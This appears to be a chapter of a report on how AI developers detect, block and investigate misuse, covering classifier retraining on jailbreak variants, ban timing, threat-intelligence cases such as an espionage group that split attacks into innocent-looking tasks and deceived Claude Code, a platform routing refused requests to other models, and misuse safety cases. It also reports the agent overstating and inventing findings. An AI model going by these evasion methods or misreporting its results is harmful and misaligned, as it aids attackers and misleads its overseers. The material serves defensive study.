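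Delaying a ban hides less from a chatbot's attackers than it did in the image study. Chen and colleagues' classifier kept answering normally until the ban, so the ban was the only sign of detection. A chatbot has to block a dangerous answer at once, and the attacker sees that block no matter when the ban comes. Delaying the ban mainly conceals the account-level rules, such as how many flags the developer tolerates and which accounts it has linked.

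The developer can also make the block less informative, for example by showing the same message whichever classifier raised the flag. Anthropic can also use what it calls response steering. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude away from a harmful answer. The user then gets an answer with no clear sign of where the limit was.

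This has the same drawback for honest users as Fable 5's hidden limits. The protection may also be temporary, because a skilled attacker may recognise a weakened answer. Telling users clearly that a request was blocked, but not why, seems a reasonable compromise for most subjects, because they can still ask for a review.

### Retraining on newly found attacks

A developer can also quickly close the gap an attacker has found, so that the attacker has to search for another. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* because even the best defences of the time had sometimes failed publicly within hours of release.

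The researchers began with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained an input classifier on these variations and harmless prompts. Across three language models, this cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants the classifier had not been trained on by a factor of more than 15. The researchers adjusted the threshold so that the retrained classifier would not simply block more prompts overall, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

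Most of the benefit came from the generated variations. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks across both test sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the variations. A simpler defence that filtered out fixed text patterns also worked well on repeated attacks, but much less well on variants. A quick patch may therefore stop a reported jailbreak but not similar ones.

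The test attacks were also fixed in advance, so the 15-fold reduction doesn't show how well the classifier would stop an attacker who studies each update. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the technique may design new strategies to get around it. Rapid response also requires the developer to notice a successful attack, and their experiment assumed the developer could do this by analysing answers afterwards. They consider the method inadequate on its own where one answer could do serious harm, because the update would come too late. It suits misuse that takes many exchanges, since the developer may be able to block the attack before it is finished.

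*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a defence intended to shorten the delay by updating itself whenever it receives a reworded version of a prompt the model has refused. A long run of similar prompts could skew the defence too far in one direction, so it dampens updates that resemble earlier ones. The risk is hard to remove entirely, because a defence that learns from an attacker's prompts lets the attacker choose part of its training data. A developer therefore has good reason to test each update on harmless traffic before using it.

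Finding an attack before anyone uses it is better still. Anthropic collects reports through bug bounties and a public disclosure form, and it increasingly automates the search. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that an automated system attacked three generations of the company's biological-weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions as its bounties. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and matched it in the other one. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties took weeks to months.

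Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had not yet published the details. If the result holds, the company can test a retrained classifier within two days instead of waiting for another bounty. But attackers can also automate their searches, which would leave the developer much less time to respond. The developer still has some advantage because it can test its own classifiers without paying for accounts or risking a ban.

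### When to ban at once

Several signs in the logs can distinguish probing from ordinary use. A user looking for a gap in the safeguards tends to send reworded requests soon after each block, and the share of requests flagged may fall as the user makes progress. Unusual wording that recurs across unrelated dangerous subjects suggests a search for a universal jailbreak. A new account may also continue where a closed one stopped.

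Reviewers should take particular care with the first unflagged exchange after a run of flagged ones. The user may have given up and changed the subject, or an attempt may have finally succeeded. Reviewers would miss this exchange if the monitoring system showed them only the flagged ones.

These signs don't prove bad intent, since a biologist blocked by mistake also rewords her question. But she usually keeps asking about the same piece of work, and her question fits what she was doing before the first block. If the user's intent is still unclear, a warning or a temporary limit harms a legitimate user much less than a ban.

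An immediate ban is most justified when the next answer could do severe harm and the developer no longer trusts the classifier to stop it. If someone has already obtained detailed help with a biological weapon, learning more about their methods isn't worth the risk of another answer. A developer should also cut off a stolen account quickly because its owner is being harmed, but it can cancel the stolen key instead of closing the whole account.

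Watching an account for longer before banning it makes more sense if the classifiers still stop the dangerous answers and the account may lead to others. An early ban removes one account and warns the rest of the network. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the campaign from data collection to launch. Anthropic doesn't say that it delayed any bans, so the case is better evidence for early detection than for deliberate waiting. Watching can also let an attacker gain a lot when every answer is useful to them, and this campaign collected more than 13 million exchanges in total.

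A developer can limit the harm from observing an attacker by keeping the account open under stricter safeguards and deciding in advance what will end the observation. If the attacker wants help with weapons, a single harmful answer that gets through should end it. With a spam network, the developer might wait a few days to find the linked accounts and close them together. Faster investigations should shorten the wait. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

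## Investigating, banning and reporting misuse

Until such a system exists, people have to work out what a group of suspicious accounts has been doing and decide how to respond. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began that year with a tip from the messaging service WhatsApp. The tip led OpenAI's investigators to a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, whose users ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as police to collect fake fines.

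### From the first lead to the public report

The tip was valuable because many of the network's requests, such as those for translations and advertising images, could have come from an ordinary business. A messaging service carries the conversations with victims, so it may learn things from complaints that the developer cannot see in its own logs. Other cases start with an internal flag. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about a virus, and investigators then uncovered a platform that gave dozens of researchers hidden access to Claude.

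Investigators next look for other accounts in the same operation. OpenAI doesn't explain how it linked the Cambodian accounts, but its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives more detail about two other groups. One group wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Both wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location. OpenAI also examined the social network X, where accounts posting the second group's material interacted with accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT had leaked their data. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

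Such evidence can connect accounts without revealing who runs them. OpenAI concluded that both groups were "likely" from China but could not establish which institution the second one worked for. One of the X accounts had also posted images used by an earlier Chinese network, but OpenAI considered this too little to prove a connection.

Under the policy in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers then judge what users intended by reading a flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and looking at the user's behaviour over time. The Cambodian fraud was fairly obvious, since users had produced images of forged passports and legal notices. Individual guilt was much less clear, because OpenAI could not determine anyone's circumstances. Some users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape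 attempts. Criminal groups in the region are known for trapping people in debt and forcing them to run scams, so a user may also be a victim. A ban treats people forced to run scams the same as their bosses, and giving the evidence to the authorities may help the victims more.

OpenAI banned the accounts, tried to make it harder for the group to return, and shared indicators with other companies and the authorities. Indicators are details, such as web domains and internet addresses, that others can search for in their own records. The information worth sharing depends on which company receives it. In the dating-app case, Anthropic told Apple and Google who had published the apps and how the publishers had evaded app-store review, because those two companies could remove the apps. Companies also cooperate through permanent bodies. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists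 the Frontier Model Forum and the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse.

Scam victims are harder to reach than hacked organisations, because a scammer's chat history may contain only a victim's first name, while a hacker's usually identifies the target. The scammers' own messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of people, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses and doesn't report contacting any of the victims.

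Finally, the developer updates its safeguards and decides what to publish. A detailed report helps other companies recognise the same behaviour, but imitators can also learn from it, and it can expose people who may be innocent. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries in its 2026 biology cases to avoid such exposure.

### The published record

OpenAI has published threat-intelligence reports since February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks by that October. Its February 2026 report covered romance scammers, people posing as law firms and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

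One user in that report asked ChatGPT for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT refused. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of operations, and those reports gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort to suppress dissent. Investigators can therefore learn a lot from a user's routine office work, even when the model refuses the most harmful request.

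Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and September 2026. The latest covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. In one weapons case, a buyer used Claude to find goods for Russian government and defence customers and route them around European trade controls. The individual requests, for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, looked mundane.

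A developer can sometimes see an operation before anyone else does. According to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, Anthropic may see an influence campaign while its operators are still preparing it, whereas social networks can detect it once its posts are circulating.

### GTG-1002 and its critics

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it named GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people or organisations that abuse AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

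The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to software that split each attack into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The operators also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. The sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign, but only after it was under way.

Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it considered this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Waiting to ban the whole network at once would have left its targets exposed for longer. Afterwards Anthropic improved its cyberattack classifiers and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

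The most disputed claim is that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work independently. Anthropic estimated this from the speed, number and pattern of requests. People still chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from scouting a system to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Even with the longest human time and the shortest machine time, the person's share was:

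10 / (60 + 10) ≈ 14%

Claude did nearly all the work in this example if you measure by hours, but the person decided to attack. The same facts can therefore support very different descriptions of how autonomous the operation was.

Independent security researchers disputed that the attack was unprecedented and automated, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some thought Anthropic had played down the human role or was marketing its model's abilities. They also objected that security professionals already knew AI could speed up attacks. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes a mixture of alarm and scepticism. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* questions whether Anthropic had really stopped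 such an attack.

Anthropic's own report supports part of the criticism. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group also relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, and its main innovation was coordinating them, which is less than some of the publicity suggested.

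Outsiders could check very little of this because the report names no victims, lists no indicators and gives no evidence linking the group to the Chinese state. In September 2026 Anthropic stood by its account and claimed more broadly that every class of actor it had investigated now operated in the same way. It described the original campaign as the work of a "suspected" state-sponsored group, a qualification the 2025 report had not used.

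The newer report gives outsiders more to check, including indicators for several cases. One case, about Russian espionage, also has some outside support. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting on a group called Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft had described one of the methods in July. This helps confirm that the hacking took place, but only Anthropic's logs show how much of it Claude did.

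### Old methods or new abilities

Developers use the word uplift for the extra harm that AI enables someone to do. Nimmo and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and had not gained new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly describes people combining AI with websites and social media accounts. The Cambodian scams fit this description, because the network used ChatGPT to translate, write and illustrate material for familiar kinds of fraud.

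Anthropic reports that in most of its 2026 cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation. The Russian group's agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware and automatically rebuilt the malware when they did. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic no longer treats a sophisticated attack as good evidence that a well-resourced group is behind it.

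The two companies disagree less than they seem to. Attackers who use old methods can still become much more dangerous if one person can do a team's work in an afternoon. A company with only three hours to respond to an attack has little reason to care whether the method is new. The two descriptions also concern different cases, and OpenAI's statement is almost a year older.

Neither company has measured uplift directly, because that would require knowing what the same people would have done without AI. ShinyHunters had already carried out large data thefts, so the size of a theft alone is weak evidence of what AI contributed. More output also doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Most of the posts OpenAI found from the two Chinese influence campaigns got little or no visible response, and OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far a campaign spreads.

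### Biology research with unclear intent

Anthropic's September 2026 report also includes five biology cases. Anthropic knew of no earlier public evidence from a private firm that people might be misusing that firm's platform to develop biological weapons.

| Research | What the classifiers did | What Claude helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing research documents |
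| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work off stronger models | Planning and data analysis, using weak models |
| How orthopoxviruses evade the immune system | Did not block it | Drafting a complete grant application |
| Venom molecules, mainly for medicines | Let most of it through | Building a catalogue and a system for designing molecules |
| Redesigned toxins, mainly for medicines | Let most of it through | Design work and progress reports |

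All five projects could have had legitimate uses, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It was suspicious partly because of the context. For example, the chikungunya proposal appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was planned for a military institute. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. The researcher may have wanted to hide something dangerous, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished work confidential.

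Knowing a user's intentions might not be enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A model could have an honest conversation with such a scientist and still contribute to a weapon.

Anthropic banned the accounts anyway, in several cases for use from unsupported regions. It could enforce that rule without proving what the research was for. But the rule is a poor test of whether research is dangerous, because a scientist in a supported region could do the same work without breaking it. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

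The bird flu case is harder to judge as a success or failure. The classifiers reduced the possible harm by restricting the researcher to two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates provided limited, mostly clerical help. However, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks before anyone intervened.

Anthropic considers trusted access the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help. Trusted access would let a developer ask an institution about a project before the work begins, but the check would still depend on the institution being honest about its aims.

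### What outsiders can learn from the reports

Published cases are a poor basis for estimating how common misuse is. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. OpenAI's total of over 40 networks is about two a month, but the number depends on how many investigators it employs and how it divides accounts into networks. A higher count next year could mean more misuse, better detection or more reporting.

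Undetected cases don't appear in any of these totals, but outside tips could help estimate how many there are. Suppose a developer finds 60 operations itself in a year and receives tips about 20, of which it had already found eight. It has detected 40% of the operations in the tips. If the tips are a fair sample of all operations, the estimated total is:

60 × 20 / 8 = 150

Together, the developer and its informants have found 72 different operations, so about 78 remain undetected. The true number is higher if both tend to find the same conspicuous operations. This calculation requires developers to publish how many outside leads concerned operations they already knew about. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had flagged any of the Cambodian accounts before it heard from WhatsApp.

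Developers also have an interest in which cases get attention. OpenAI's June 2026 report portrayed a foreign campaign against data centres as a threat to American technological leadership, and OpenAI depends on those data centres. One of the campaigns in the report had also targeted OpenAI directly. OpenAI's interest doesn't make the findings false, and its admission that the posts had little effect makes them more credible. Still, readers who hear mainly about foreign operators may wrongly suspect the many Americans with ordinary objections to data centres.

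Other organisations can sometimes partly check a developer's report. X appears to have suspended all the accounts that had quoted the same post, independently of OpenAI's assessment. Security companies can search for published indicators in their own data, and a criminal trial may test some of the evidence in public. Outsiders can check much less when a report contains only the developer's summary of private conversations, as in most of the biology cases.

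### Appeals, returning users and other models

Users can appeal an OpenAI ban, but the company's headline figures don't show how often appeals succeed. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports that the company made to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse cases in the first half of 2026, along with several hundred government requests for user data, but no matching totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* is the company's yearly report on content moderation under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

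The share of appeals that succeed would reveal only some mistakes, because an innocent user may give up or open another account instead of appealing. A scientist banned because of her location may also gain nothing by appealing, even if her work is harmless, because the reason for the ban is correct.

Banned users often return. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location. The platform's operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and researchers still reached Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

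The platform also sent requests to more permissive models from other developers when Claude would refuse them. The platform's developer built an automatic test to check that those requests didn't reach Claude. Claude wrote much of the routing software because the developer had presented it as a way to avoid unnecessary refusals. From Anthropic's point of view, the classifier had kept the most dangerous requests away from its model, but how much safer this made the public depended on how useful the other models were.

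For this reason, banning users works better when developers share what they find. Anthropic told the other affected AI companies about the platform, which gave them a chance to close its accounts too. Such warnings have no effect on the misuse of locally run models. According to OpenAI, one Chinese influence effort based its strategy on such models, although some of its operators still used ChatGPT.

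A developer that recognises an operator returning after a ban may learn more about the operator's project. Anthropic learned from renewed activity on the chikungunya platform that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

### When to tell the police

Someone banned from a service can still hurt people. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without notifying the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

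O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that an automated system had detected the account, and that human reviewers had considered whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning". The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated calling the police over the user's descriptions of gun violence, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

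CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI defended a high threshold for reporting users, arguing that unnecessary reports raise privacy concerns and that an unannounced police visit can be distressing. These concerns are valid, since people also write about violence in fiction or when they are angry or afraid. But requiring an imminent threat excludes people whose plans develop slowly. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so it may well not have been imminent when the reviewers read the conversations.

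The police might have been able to combine a warning with other information. They had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet. Roblox, the gaming platform, had also banned an account belonging to the shooter. Each organisation had only some of this information. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI was in a poor position to judge the danger from the conversations alone.

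O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it discovered it today. A user no longer has to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a referral. The company had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before the letter. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when the changes took effect. If they were in force before February, reviewing old bans under the new criteria could have led OpenAI to refer the account to police before the shooting. A developer that lowers its threshold therefore has good reason to recheck its most serious past cases, if it still has the records.

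The ban had also failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered a second account only after police released her name, and it then passed the account to them. It promised to get better at detecting returning users and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for meeting these commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

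OpenAI has also changed its policy wording on contacting the police. It wrote in an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, that it "may" refer cases to the police when they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Its April 2026 policy commits it to notifying the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The newer version leaves less discretion once reviewers have found such a risk, but they still have to decide what counts as imminent and credible.

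Courts may decide whether a developer has a legal duty to report. Victims and others affected by the shooting had filed 37 lawsuits by September 2026, according to *Nạn nhân vụ xả súng ở Canada đệ đơn kiện OpenAI* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The plaintiffs claim that safety staff had warned executives of a credible threat. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, denied that politics or public relations had influenced the decision.

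British Columbia filed its own suit that month, alleging that OpenAI's leaders declined to make a referral that reviewers had recommended. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* adds that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to share the data but did not require it to. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that the claims are untested and that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

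OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals had led to arrests. The total could have risen because of the new criteria, more users or more threats. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to breaking down referrals by country or publishing their outcomes.

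OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described plans to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend in Florida. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning firearms, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*.

In Brazil, police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, Rijo reports. The replies could matter to either side, because they may show whether the man was pursuing his own plan or responding to something the chatbot had suggested.

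## Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

A developer's refusal rate, bounty results and number of banned accounts aren't enough by themselves to establish that a model is safe to release. The developer also needs a safety case, an argument that connects those figures to the harm people could do with the model. Shah and colleagues, following a British defence standard, define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

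The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable enough to help an attacker. Once it is, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore such safety cases.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through the argument for an imaginary developer that wants to show its safeguarded model adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm. The attackers in the example are novices, meaning individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

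The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. As in Anthropic's bounties, red-teamers try to get answers to a fixed set of harmful requests, and the developer grades each answer against the model's answer without safeguards. The developer then plots a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours.

Banning the testers would interrupt this work, so the developer tells them each time they would have lost an account and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes two days and a tester would have lost five accounts, the developer adds ten days.

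The next step is to estimate how many attackers this effort would deter. Experts judge how long would-be attackers are willing to keep going, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both without the model and with an unguarded version of it. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards only slow the attacker down:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number a novice would make per month with the unguarded model, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards to get those answers. The chance of success is p_pre with the unguarded model and p_post with the guarded one. If three months of work also require six months of evasion, an attacker with the guarded model has the same chance of success after nine months as an attacker with the unguarded model has after three.

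The last step brings in the harm:

risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this formula, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected harm from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. To find the harm the model adds, the developer calculates the risk with the guarded model and subtracts the risk that would exist without it.

### An example with invented numbers

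Suppose 100 people attempt an attack each year, each successful attack causes $1 billion of damage, and safeguards triple the time attackers need to make the same progress.

| Time the person is willing to spend | People per year | Chance of success without the model | With the unguarded model | With the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 3 months | 15 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
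| 9 months | 5 | 1% | 10% | 2% |

Multiplying the number of people by their chances of success gives 0.065 expected successes a year without the model, 0.96 with the unguarded model and 0.13 with the guarded one. The unguarded model therefore adds $895 million of expected damage a year, and the guarded model adds $65 million. More than three-quarters of that $65 million comes from the five most persistent people. The 80 who give up after a month add nothing, because evading the safeguards leaves them only about ten days for useful work.

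Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change | Damage the guarded model adds per year |
|---|---|
| None | $65 million |
| Ten people willing to spend nine months instead of five, and 75 willing to spend one month | $115 million |
| Ten times as many attempts | $650 million |
| Ten times as much damage per success | $650 million |
| A public universal jailbreak removes the evasion time | $895 million |
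| Safeguards multiply the time by nine instead of three | $0 |

Evasion time has the largest effect of any single change, and it is the input that red-teaming can measure. But the result is also proportional to the number of attempts and the damage per success, and experts could easily be wrong about each by a factor of ten. The true figure would be $6.5 billion if both estimates were ten times too low, and $650,000 if both were ten times too high. Whether a developer with a limit of $100 million passes would therefore depend mainly on two estimates that red-teaming cannot improve.

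The method is more dependable for comparing safeguards. In the example, the safeguards remove 93% of the added damage regardless of the number of attempts or the damage per success, because both figures cancel out. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn against making every estimate pessimistic, since constant false alarms would burden companies needlessly.

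### Watching for failure after release

A safety case can suddenly become outdated if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after release and lets it search the internet for new methods. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough that a novice might buy them. If the estimated risk is approaching the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

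Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects, so responding within a month would be enough. A month would be far too long for a harm that takes a few days, and they leave that problem open. Many cyberattacks are this fast, including the theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates that took about three hours.

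The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. Another doubtful assumption is that attackers send the guarded model the same requests, in the same order, that they would send an unguarded one. A sensible attacker would use the guarded model only for the hardest steps and a more permissive model for the rest.

The restriction to novices leaves out the state-backed groups and professional scientists in Anthropic's threat reports. For these users, the developer has to show separately that the model gives little dangerous help, or build another case. The developer also has to argue that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues thought deliberate deception by the model was unlikely to be a problem here, partly because 2025 models did not seem able to deceive reliably enough to get through safety testing.

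### What developers should show and outsiders can check

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process that leads to such a case. A developer should:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what it is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep dangerous people off the system and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
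3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either producing some of it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the explanation with outside reviewers.

The Institute also suggests publishing a version with sensitive details removed. The Institute doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so two developers could follow all five steps and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

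The developer first has to define failure precisely enough that two reviewers would agree, which is harder than it looks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that sells such testing, does this. Graders rate the request before they read the answer, because a harmless answer can make a malicious question look innocent. They then rate how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Providing a working scanner for software flaws is a medium-severity failure if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

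The August 2026 survey by Isabella Duan and colleagues, published by GovAI, compares safeguards across the leading developers, whereas the Institute asks one developer to justify one system. For each practice, the survey reviews how developers apply it, what evidence supports it, where it falls short and what research should come next. It treats evaluation before release as a separate practice that informs both the decision to release a model and the design of the other safeguards.

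The public evidence on Anthropic's classifiers has obvious gaps when measured against the Institute's third step. For example, it doesn't include the share of flags that are correct or a breakdown of Fable 5's testing hours.

Outsiders can demonstrate that a jailbreak exists, but they cannot prove that none exists. Someone with an ordinary account can test the classifiers as they are that day, but cannot tell whether the developer links accounts correctly or how quickly it acts on a flag. Checking these things requires access to logs and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, argues that embedded assessments let assessors examine more deeply the risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Even an assessor with full access to the logs would learn little about how many people are planning attacks, which is one of the two numbers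 that most affected the result in the example.

### Attackers who use open-weight models

Even a sound safety case for one model can achieve little if attackers can use another. The strongest objection to the whole approach is that attackers can avoid all these layers by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights.

Oathout and colleagues report that, in a September 2026 test, Scale AI ran 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts on six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model counted an answer as a violation if it was attack-oriented and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

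The difference is large, but the test measures how readily the models comply more than how dangerous their answers are. An answer could be specific enough to act on and still not work. Each prompt was a single message, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, with human experts judging the results. The 44% was the highest rate among the six models, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of open-weight models. But people who download a model can retrain it to refuse less, so a determined attacker might get more than 44%. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing.

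Supporters of safeguards reply that the open model is less capable. Classifiers on the best closed models guard the capabilities that no downloadable model has yet, and they give defenders time to prepare before open models catch up. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that open models were less than a year behind. That estimate predates Fable 5 and the open models of 2026, so the lag may have changed.

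The value of a delay also differs between tasks. According to Anthropic, the weaker models that matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report included Kimi K2.7, whose developer, Moonshot, is known for publishing its models' weights. Fable 5 therefore had no lead left to protect for that work. Anthropic says its Mythos-class models were still ahead of every other model in their harder abilities, and those are the abilities for which a delay has value.

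In the invented example, keeping safeguards on for a year instead of releasing the model unguarded avoids about $830 million of expected damage. If an open model then reaches the same ability, attacks cause $960 million in damage a year whatever the first developer does. The developer's guarded model now adds nothing to the risk, so its safety case looks perfect even though the world is far more dangerous. A safety case for a single product cannot show this increased danger because it subtracts the harm that would happen anyway.

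The delay therefore has lasting value only if defenders use it. Clymer and colleagues mention using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. If such work halved attackers' chances of success by the time the open model arrived, the damage after that would be $480 million a year instead of $960 million. This is also the best argument for giving defenders early access to the strongest models.

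### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government had to decide whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough, and it had no agreed standard for judging them. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic received the order that afternoon and shut both models down for everyone.

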